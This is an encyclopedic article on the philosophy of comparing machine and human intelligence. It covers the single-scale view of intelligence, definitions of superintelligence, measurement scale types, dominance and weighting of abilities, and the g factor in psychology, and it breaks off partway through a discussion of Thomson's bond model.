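# Superhuman Machine Intelligence, the Single Scale of Intelligence, and Humanlike Minds as the Model

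## The idea of a single scale of intelligence

Superhuman machine intelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at all or nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the subject often picture intelligence as a line, with animals near the low end, people further along, and machines moving up from below until they reach and pass people. This picture assumes a single scale on which all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this view the linear model. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. A forecast of exponential growth in machine intelligence also relies on a single scale, since it needs some quantity that grows.

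The idea of a single scale of intelligence appeared early in the history of computing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good thought that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He wrote that engineers could then probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used an analogy to extend the scale above humans. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good imagined would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

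The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the line into stages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the best AI system of the day is far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". A later machine roughly matches that baseline. If its abilities keep growing, it matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity and eventually reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond that. Bostrom's baseline is a representative adult with access to the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. He fixes it at its 2014 level, so it does not rise as people get better tools. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, describes one more marker on the graph, the "crossover", where the AI supplies most of the inputs to its further growth. According to the guide,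 the shape of the curve is probably an example rather than a prediction.

These stages depend on a single scale to different degrees. A machine that scores below people on every reasonable metric is below human level, even if no one metric is the correct one. Once the machine is better than people at some things and worse at others, the comparison depends on the metric. One metric may put the machine level with people this year and another only in ten years, so "parity with the human baseline" has no date until someone picks a metric. Parity with all of humanity is even harder to place, since it also requires some way of adding up the abilities of billions of people, who may or may not work together. The crossover doesn't have this problem because it concerns who does the work of improving the machine, which one could in principle estimate without any measure of intelligence.

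### Definitions of intelligence and superintelligence

Much of the literature defines intelligence by what it achieves. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for features common to the definitions psychologists had proposed. They found that these definitions describe an individual who deals with an external environment and has goals at which it can succeed to a greater or lesser extent. The definitions also stress learning, which implies situations that the individual could not have foreseen. Legg and Hutter summarize these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information back from them. The definition mentions no particular faculty. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning,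 planning and abstract thought, and they allow that other capacities, including some that people lack, could produce the same effect. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes their definition as among the closest that researchers have to a consensus.

On this approach, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that even a very simple system that uses information to reach a goal will succeed in some environments, and that no finite system could succeed at every goal in every environment.

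Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals does not by itself supply a single scale. If one agent trades well and navigates badly, and another does the reverse, which of them has more of this ability depends on how much weight trading gets relative to navigation. Legg and Hutter call this weighting problem fundamental, and their formal measure settles it by a rule. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains, the measure covers every environment that a computer could in principle generate and gives the simpler ones more weight. It places agents on one line, from the simplest reactive agents to a theoretically optimal one, though nobody can apply it directly to real systems. One can therefore build a single scale on the definition by choosing weights, but much of the dispute is about whether any choice of weights is better than arbitrary.

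Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several definitions with different requirements, including these three from authors whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes AGI as AI "that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, treats AGI as an abstract notion with no intrinsic tie to human characteristics. He thinks the literature concentrates on human-level AGI because a concrete target makes evaluation easier. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system "strict AGI" if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's.

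DeepMind's version does not need a single scale. An assessor could compare the system with people on one task at a time and count the results. The assessor would still need a list of tasks and a decision about where one task ends and the next begins, and a different list could change the verdict. Schneider's strict AGI instead requires a system to resemble a human mind. A chatbot with far more recall than any person would fail because its recall is too good. Schneider says developers would have to "dumb down" today's systems in some respects for them to qualify.

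Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea of superintelligence to Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom defines superintelligence a little more loosely, as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

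Good and Bostrom both define their terms by comparing machines with people activity by activity. A machine that wins every comparison is ahead however the activities are weighted, so neither definition needs a single scale. Good's definition allows no exceptions, so a machine that outdid everyone at everything except comic verse would not qualify. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some exceptions, and "of interest" requires someone to choose the domains, so weighting can still matter in borderline cases. But his definition does not depend on the graph he draws elsewhere in the same book, so showing that the graph has no well-defined vertical axis would not by itself show that superintelligence, as he defines it, is impossible or meaningless.

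### Ranks, equal steps and ratios

People who accept a single scale of intelligence may still mean different things by it, because scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens developed the standard classification of scales in the 1940s. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he classified scales by which sets of numbers are equally legitimate. Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, so a claim about length should hold in both. A claim that is true in one legitimate set of numbers but false in another reflects the choice of numbers.

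Placings in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only order. They show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether the lead was a hundredth of a second or a lap. Any numbers that keep the runners in the same order would work as well as 1, 2 and 3. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the hardness of minerals as another example. If intelligence had a scale of this kind, we could rank any two minds, but not say how much smarter one was than the other.

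Temperature in Celsius forms an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal steps. *Interval scaling* (2021) gives the usual example that the difference between 20 and 30 degrees is the same as the difference between 10 and 20. Yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of only 1.36. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes more generally that "n times as warm" has no meaning independent of the chosen scale for temperatures of this kind. On an interval scale of intelligence, "much smarter" would have a meaning if the speaker were comparing the gap with another one, such as the gap between an average adult and a brilliant one.

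A ratio scale adds a true zero, and "twice as smart" would make sense only on a scale of this kind. Length is measured on a ratio scale, and so is temperature in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero. The two Celsius readings above are about 293 and 283 in kelvin, so the warmer day is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that current use of Stevens's terms ignores criticisms as old as the typology, along with decades of later work in data analysis. They are mainly concerned with its use in guiding the design of statistical software. The distinctions are good enough for the narrower task of checking whether "much smarter" or "twice as smart" has a definite meaning.

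The distinctions matter because arguments about superhuman AI often depend on the size of the gaps between minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes his version of the line in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He marks a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein, puts the two humans almost side by side, and extends the line far to the right. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged much further right. The two men agreed about the order, so their disagreement has content only if distances on the line are meaningful.

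Yudkowsky bases his spacing on brain design, because Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. But a small difference in brain design might make a large difference in what a mind can do. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* raises a similar objection. It accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the inference that the human range on the line must be narrow and that AI would therefore cross it very quickly. Good's 1962 version spaced the line by the cost of building the machine. Cost and brain design are reasonable things to estimate, but neither is the same as the ability to achieve goals, and a gap that looks small in one may be large in another. IQ scores do not help, since they give a person's standing relative to other people. Legg and Hutter set them aside for machines and look for an absolute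 measure.

Calling one mind "twice as smart" as another requires a scale with a true zero. According to Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and only occasionally concern themselves with a true zero. Speed does have a zero. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide to Bostrom's book, says that a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by a given factor. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer is twice as smart as a less powerful one because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can also forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. No one can check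 a claim that some future AI will be a thousand times smarter than people until it is restated as a claim about speed, memory or some other quantity with a zero.

### Three separate questions

The debate about superhuman AI runs together three questions that have separate answers.

- Do all minds fall on one line from less to more intelligent?
- Is the human mind general, or is it specialised for a limited range of tasks and surroundings?
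- Must machine intelligence resemble human intelligence, whether in its pattern of abilities or in its inner workings?

A person can accept a single scale of intelligence and still deny that machine minds would resemble human ones. Legg and Hutter hold roughly this view. They want a measure that ranks agents of every kind, and they insist that it should not depend on any particular senses, goals or hardware. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale but concede that the view is coherent. If there were such a scale, a machine that went from below human intelligence to above it would have to pass through a human level overall, but it could do so with a very different mix of strengths, much as hikers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths.

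The definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) needs no single scale of intelligence, yet Good expected the first such machine to bear some resemblance to human minds. He thought it would most likely incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry and that Man would probably build it "in his own image". Machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

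Whether the human mind is general is a separate question from whether all minds fit on a single scale. A specialised human mind could still have a place on the scale, if there is one, and a very general human mind would not guarantee that every other mind is comparable with it. But human generality does affect whether people are a suitable yardstick. If the human mind is one specialised kind among many, then "human-level" describes a list of things that people happen to do well, and a machine could be highly capable without matching the list.

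People have been asking these questions for more than sixty years. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discussed how people and machines compare in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*; a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) dates the RAND version to 30 September 1960 and a printing in the magazine *Datamation* to March 1963. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly treated Bostrom's graph as typical of how technical people draw intelligence. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, he denies that intelligence is a single dimension and that human minds are general-purpose, and he expects minds built on silicon to be unlike ours. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is his treatment of the nature of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel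 answer "no" to the questions about ranking and resemblance, and hold that every intelligence, including ours, is narrow in some ways and general to some degree.

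## Comparing minds that differ in many abilities

Kelly argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. This is a stronger claim than denying that intelligence has a single scale, since a person can reject the single scale and still accept that some pairs of minds can be ranked. Whether Kelly's conclusion follows depends on how we compare things that differ in several respects at once. Economists and philosophers have studied that problem in areas such as health, democracy and voters' preferences.

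### Kelly's argument from many dimensions

Kelly's argument on The Technium begins with the claim that there is no ladder of species. He likens the ranking of minds to the old idea that fish, reptiles, mammals and humans stand on successive rungs of evolution. He prefers a circular family tree, first devised by David Hillis of the University of Texas, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches and bacteria, like people, have three billion years of successful reproduction behind them, so Kelly counts them all as equally evolved. He lists eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any ascending order of intelligence among them. He allows that they might all have the same general intelligence, but researchers have many metrics for many kinds of cognition and no single metric that would show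 this.

Kelly's list of animals supports his case better than the family tree does, because species that have been evolving for equally long can still differ on a single scale. Elephants, for example, are heavier than mice. The lack of a metric for intelligence is evidence only about the state of research, and Kelly grants at the end of the essay that someone might discover a universal one.

Kelly's next premise is that every mind combines strong abilities with weak ones. He says a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any person, while some of its other abilities are weaker than ours. He makes the same point about calculators, which are better than we are at arithmetic, and search engines, which are better at one kind of memory.

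Kelly adds that no designer can optimise every dimension of a product at once, so a mind that does everything will do each job worse than a specialist would. He predicts that artificial minds will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He cites physical machines as a precedent. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

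The engineering premise is true of many products, but it compares a generalist with specialists. A superhuman machine would have to beat people, not every specialised machine, and people are far from the limits of what is possible in arithmetic, recall and much else. A mobile phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it calculates, stores text and keeps time better than its owner. Trade-offs are also sharpest when resources are fixed. A designer who can add hardware may be able to improve some abilities without giving up others.

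Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than we do is also in tension with his conclusion. The prediction makes sense only if we understand what such a machine would be, and such a machine would surely count as smarter than us. The phrase "smarter than us" therefore has a meaning in at least that case, even if Kelly is right that the case will not arise.

More than half a century earlier, Armer's *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* had similarly described intelligence as a continuum with n dimensions, and compared it with transport by jet, ship, jeep and foot. A jet is the fastest, a ship carries the most, a jeep can cross rough ground and a walker can climb a staircase. Which is best depends on the cargo and the route. But we can call a new jet better than an old one without knowing the route if it flies faster and further, uses less fuel and has more seats.

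### The list of abilities and their weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument against the single scale. To give a system one score for general intelligence, they say, an assessor would have to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type by importance, measure the system on all of them, and combine the results. The formula might be more complicated than an average, so that serious incompetence at an important task lowers the total however well the system does elsewhere. They hold that if one such method, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

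The first difficulty is choosing which abilities to compare. Identifying the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is not obvious that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out ignores a large part of what most people's minds do and much of what AI researchers have tried to build, while including it requires the assessor to decide how much weight it gets relative to the puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same difficulty about grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues.

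They also don't think that human performance can determine which abilities belong on the list. People succeed in a narrow range of surroundings, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. We cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, but nobody proposes them as the standard. The human standard has also changed over time. For example, people stopped regarding mastery of chess as a peak of intellect once machines had achieved it.

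This argument is strong against a precise score but weaker against comparisons, because two models can give a system different scores and still produce the same ranking. Model Y might rate the system at 71 only because it uses larger units. To show that a comparison is arbitrary, one needs a plausible rival model that reverses the order, and sometimes none exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

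How often plausible models reverse the order depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate. If minds that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, most sensible weightings will produce the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the correlations are weak between species and, to some extent, within them. If they are right, a single number leaves out a great deal of information.

### Being better at everything

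The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in 2017 in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He points out that superintelligence could exist even if everything Kelly says about dimensions, human minds and limits is true, since it only has to outperform us. Felten regards it as an open question whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but he says Kelly is simply wrong to conclude that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless.

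Felten gives an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. Felten says that every major league center fielder is far better than he is at each of these skills. We can therefore conclude that they are all better center fielders than he is without deciding how much throwing matters compared with running.

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. The principle that whatever dominates is better overall is called Strong Pareto, and Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, find it highly compelling. They argue that each dimension has a direction, so a higher place on it counts in favour of being better overall, and this is enough to decide the comparison when nothing counts against it.

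One might object that more of an ability is not always better. A mind that remembered every trivial detail, for example, might think less clearly. Hedden and Nebel handle such cases by redescribing the dimension as closeness to the ideal amount. For memory, that would mean scoring useful recall instead of total recall.

Dominance produces a partial order, which is a ranking that can leave some pairs uncompared. Ancestry is a familiar example. Your grandmother is your ancestor, but you and your cousin are not ancestors of each other, and ancestry is still a well-defined relation. If one mind dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third, so the comparisons that exist are consistent with each other.

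A reader who commented at Princeton CITP found the baseball example not entirely satisfying. The reader wrote that we pretty much know the component skills of a center fielder, and asked whether we understand intelligence as well. Dominance removes the need to weight abilities, but it still requires a list of them, and the machine might lose at an ability missing from the list. Another commenter argued that machines will never have emotional intelligence. If that were right, no machine could dominate a person, however far ahead it was at everything else.

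Felten expected a long period in which machines are better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others. He thought that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we will probably keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. Both forecasts describe a period in which neither people nor machines dominate the other, so any overall comparison has to weight the different abilities or use some substitute for weights.

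### An example with three abilities

Suppose that recall, arithmetic and planning are the only abilities that matter, and that each is scored from 0 to 10. The last two columns each combine the three scores into a single composite score. One weights the abilities equally, while the other gives planning a weight of 0.6 and recall and arithmetic 0.2 each.

| | Recall | Arithmetic | Planning | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
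|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

Machine B dominates the human, so it comes out ahead with both sets of weights and would with any others, as long as none is negative. The comparison between Machine A and the human depends on the weights. A wins by 7 to 6 with equal weights and loses by 5.4 to 6 when planning counts for more.

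If planning has weight *w* and the other two abilities share the rest, A's composite score is 9(1 − *w*) + 3*w*, or 9 − 6*w*. The human's score is 6 whatever the weights, so A is ahead when *w* is below one half and behind when it is above. Two people may therefore disagree about whether A is smarter even if they agree about every fact in the table and give planning similar weights, such as 0.45 and 0.55.

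Counting the abilities on which each mind wins gives every ability the same weight, so the result depends on how someone drew up the list. A beats the human on two abilities out of three. But if an assessor splits planning into planning a day, planning a year and planning around other people, and A trails by 3 to 6 on each, the human wins by three abilities to two.

Counting the abilities on which one mind beats another can also produce a cycle. Suppose three minds have scores of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three abilities. The first beats the second on two abilities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, and it means that comparing these minds in pairs cannot identify the smartest.

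The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study such comparisons in general and conclude that they are often vague. They discuss a proposal by the linguist Galit Sassoon, who suggests that we call someone intelligent if the person reaches a threshold on enough dimensions, and tentatively that we compare people by how many thresholds they reach. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two people could reach the same thresholds even though one of them is better at everything. With a threshold of 5 in the table above, the human and Machine B both pass on all three abilities and so tie, even though B dominates. A checklist of human-level abilities has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure how far a system exceeds the human level.

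### Units

The ranking by average also depends on the scale used for each ability. The table scores every ability from 0 to 10. If an assessor scores only planning out of 100 instead, the human has 60 for planning, A has 30 and B has 70. The averages are then 24 for the human, 16 for A and about 29 for B. B still comes first, but A now falls below the human, although nobody's abilities have changed.

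In a weighted sum of abilities, multiplying the planning scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight on planning by ten. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone states the units, and different abilities have no common unit. Recall might be measured in facts and arithmetic in sums per minute. To add the two, an assessor must decide how many recalled facts count as much as one additional sum per minute.

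Testers often remove the differences in units by dividing each score by how much scores vary within some group. The choice of group then affects how much each ability counts in the comparison. If the group's members all plan about equally well, a small lead in planning becomes a large one after the division. Using a different group could therefore reverse the ranking of the same two minds.

The problem is worse for an ability that has only an ordinal scale. An assessor could then legitimately replace planning scores of 3, 6 and 7 with 3, 12 and 13, which keep the same order. With equal weights, the human now averages 8 and A averages 7. No such change affects dominance, since it depends only on the order of the minds on each ability.

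If every ability has a true zero, multiplying scores instead of adding them removes the effect of units. The products in the original table are 216 for the human, 243 for A and 567 for B. Reporting planning out of 100 makes each product ten times larger and leaves the order unchanged. D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe a general version in which the assessor raises each score to a power before multiplying, and the powers serve as weights. They argue that nothing uniquely fixes the powers. The ranking still depends on which ones the assessor chooses. With powers of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the human scores 6 and A about 4.7, so A again ranks below the human.

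### How demanding dominance is

Dominance avoids these choices, but it may be very hard for a machine to achieve. Suppose a machine has a 0.95 chance of beating people on any given ability, and the results for different abilities are independent. Its chance of winning on all 20 of 20 abilities is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For 100 abilities, the chance is under 0.01. To have an even chance of winning on all 100, the machine would need a chance of about 0.993 on each.

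Independence is a strong assumption. If winning on one ability makes winning on the others more likely, the chance of winning on all of them rises. In the extreme case, where a win on one ability guarantees a win on all the others, the chance of winning on all 100 is 0.95. If 20 abilities form four independent groups, and a win on one ability guarantees a win on the rest of its group, the chance of winning on all 20 is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 0.81. How strongly abilities are correlated in people and in machines is an empirical question.

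The figures also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. A machine is less likely to win on all of 100 abilities than on all of 20 if the extra ones are new. If the 100 are the original 20 split into smaller parts, their results will probably be correlated, and the true chance of winning on all of them will be well above the figure for independent abilities. The choice of human opponent matters too, since outdoing the cleverest person at each activity, as Good's ultraintelligent machine must, is much harder than outdoing an average one.

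### "Virtually all domains"

The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence makes the definition much easier to meet. If a machine has a 0.95 chance of winning on each of 100 independent abilities, its chance of winning on all of them is under 0.01. Its chance of losing on no more than five is about 0.62, and its chance of losing on no more than ten is about 0.99.

A count of the domains in which a machine beats people treats each domain as equally important, but the few exceptions could matter a lot. A machine that beat people at 99 things but could not learn anything new would disappoint almost everyone who wanted a superintelligence, while one that beat people at 99 things but wrote poor limericks would not. Both get the same count, so to distinguish them we have to weight abilities by how much they matter.

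Bostrom's requirement that the machine *greatly* exceed human performance makes the overall comparison depend less on how the domains are weighted. Suppose that the machine leads by 3 points in most domains and trails by 3 in the few others, on scales that an assessor is willing to add. It loses overall only if those few domains carry more than half of the total weight. If it leads by 30 points and trails by 3, they would have to carry more than about 91 per cent. Few people would give a handful of domains so much weight, so nearly every weighting that people would accept puts the machine ahead.

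That reply assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention composite formulas in which it cannot, so failure at an important type of task keeps the total low. For example, a surgeon who cannot recognise a kidney is not a good surgeon, however dexterous. Bostrom's definition therefore only partly avoids the need to weight abilities. Its result is clear when the exceptions are trivial by anyone's standards, but uncertain when they include an ability that others depend on.

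### Meaningless, undefined and vague comparisons

Kelly's word "meaningless" has a fairly precise counterpart in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no method of doing this can satisfy all of five seemingly plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to words with many dimensions by treating each dimension as a voter. For intelligence, one ballot would rank minds by recall and another by arithmetic.

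Spelled out in full for this setting, the conditions are reasonable enough to look like part of what "smarter overall" means:

- The method uses only the order of the minds on each ability.
- It ranks every pair of minds, and the ranking never goes in a circle.
- It works for any combination of scores.
- A mind that is better at everything ranks higher.
- The ranking of two minds depends on their own scores and not on anyone else's.
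- No single ability always decides the result.

No method satisfies all of them. If the meaning of "smarter" required every one, no way of combining abilities would be acceptable, and we could only say that one mind is smarter than another in a particular respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call such a word incoherent. They doubt that many words are incoherent, because people successfully use words like "healthy" and "athletic" without restricting them to a single dimension.

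The theorem no longer applies if we drop one of its conditions. A weighted sum does this by using more than the order on each ability, and dominance does it by leaving some pairs unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also consider dropping the demand that the method work for any combination of scores. They say that, with "intelligent", it may be quite unlikely that someone has extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so we might not mind if the method gave no answer in that case. This argument is weaker for machines, which may well combine abilities in ways that no person does. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also report that several weaker versions of the condition still lead to impossibility.

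Hedden and Nebel examine a further threat, a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about dimensions that have different types of scale. Intelligence could easily have such dimensions. The number of facts recalled has a true zero, for instance, while judges might only be able to put plans in order. According to the theorem, any method that satisfies certain plausible conditions must base the ranking on one group of dimensions and ignore the others. That would be absurd for intelligence, since an ability that never affected the ranking would hardly be part of intelligence.

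Hedden and Nebel avoid this result by distinguishing a change of unit from a change in what is being measured. Suppose the numbers for every object's length, width and height double. Either the objects are twice as big in each direction, or someone has switched from inches to half inches. The standard framework includes only the numbers, so it can't distinguish these cases, and it requires the ranking to stay the same in both. Hedden and Nebel accept this requirement for a change of unit but see no reason to accept it for a real change. A ranking of minds should not depend on whether we count recalled facts singly or in thousands, but it might well change if every mind recalled a thousand times as much. If the requirement doesn't apply to real changes, the conditions no longer imply that one group of dimensions determines the whole ranking.

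Hedden and Nebel's result removes a mathematical reason for thinking that no weights for intelligence could make sense. It does not supply those weights, because they do not offer a correct way of combining dimensions, and they suspect that no one method suits every concept.

Even if "smarter" has a meaning, it may be undefined for some pairs of minds. On the strictest version of this view, one mind is at least as smart as another only if it is at least as good at every ability. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this leads to "rampant incompleteness", because two minds can't be ranked if each is better than the other at even one ability. For example, a grandmaster's chess computer would not rank below its owner, because it plays better chess.

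A looser version counts one mind as smarter than another if every acceptable set of weights puts it ahead. Hedden and Nebel mention such orderings, which the economist Amartya Sen developed for work on inequality. The chess computer now ranks below its owner, provided every acceptable weighting gives chess only a modest share. In the example with three abilities, Machine A ranks above the human if all the acceptable weights for planning are below one half. If some are above one half and some below, A and the human cannot be ranked. This version also fits how people on both sides of the debate talk. Bostrom appeals to "any reasonable metric" when he places the AI of 2014 below people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel appeal to almost any plausible metric when they call chess machines narrow.

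The remaining possibility is that "smarter" is vague, as "tall" is. D'Ambrosio and Hedden illustrate this with health. Bill has great muscles and bones and a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his. In a long series of possible Suzys, each has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy as he is, but there is no clear point at which this changes. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain the vagueness by saying that there are several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. A comparison is determinately true if it holds on all of them, determinately false if it fails on all of them, and borderline otherwise.

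This differs from the view that some comparisons are undefined. If A and the human have no ranking, then neither is at least as smart as the other. If "smarter" is vague, one of them may be at least as smart as the other, but it is indeterminate which. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards vagueness but officially leave the question open, and Hedden and Nebel are also sympathetic to the view that every pair has a ranking. The difference matters little for comparing people with machines, because on either view B is smarter than the human and the verdict on A depends on which weights are acceptable.

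The purpose of a comparison can narrow the range of acceptable weights. A warehouse choosing a mind for stock control might reasonably give planning a weight between 0.1 and 0.3. A would then score from 8.4 down to 7.2 against the human's 6, so it is the smarter choice for that job anywhere in that range. The organisers of an expedition might give planning a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A would then score from 6.6 down to 5.4, which could be above or below the human's 6, so the organisers would learn more from the three separate scores than from being told which mind is smarter.

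## General intelligence in people and other animals

The choice of weights for different abilities matters less if minds that do well at one thing also tend to do well at others, as human minds do. Someone who scores above average on a vocabulary test will probably also score above average on tests of arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning. This correlation is the best evidence that something like a single scale exists for at least one kind of mind, though psychologists have argued for more than a century about what it means.

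### Spearman's finding and the g factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman made the pattern a subject of research in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how finely people could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. His subjects included pupils at a village school and at what he called a high-class school. He concluded that there was a "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function". According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had difficulty saying exactly what his general factor measured, but he thought it reflected a kind of "mental energy".

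A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation. In people, the correlations between mental tests are almost always above 0, though they vary in size. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the g factor is the statistical factor that summarises it.

A small example shows how to extract such a factor. Suppose that many people take four tests and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The next step is to look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. As the four tests are interchangeable here, each gets a weight of ½. The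 variance of the sum has two parts:

- The four tests contribute 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1.
- The twelve ordered pairs of different tests contribute 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 1.5.

The total, 2.5, is the component's eigenvalue. One number per person therefore captures 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5 per cent, of the variance in the four tests. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each.

That percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25 per cent, and ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 would give 55. Factor analysis in the strict sense does not count variance that belongs to a single test toward the common factor, so the factor's share in the example would be 50 per cent instead of 62.5.

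The share in real test batteries is usually smaller than in the example. Estimates for people are around 40 per cent in *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) and about half in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024). Ten tests that all correlated at one third would produce a share of 40 per cent. So g is a substantial part of how people differ on mental tests, but on the lower figure most of the variation is specific to narrower groups of tests or to single tests. Plenty of people are much better at some things than at others.

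### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was that people differ in one underlying quantity that every mental task draws on. Later researchers suggested that this quantity might be processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. In a 2006 paper, *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that such factors play a major role in intelligence but say that researchers have not generally accepted any of them as the single cause of g.

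Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, thought the correlations could arise without any such quantity. He proposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Scores on two tests correlate because the samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A person does well on both tests partly because the bonds the tests share happen to be strong, even though none of those bonds is a general ability.

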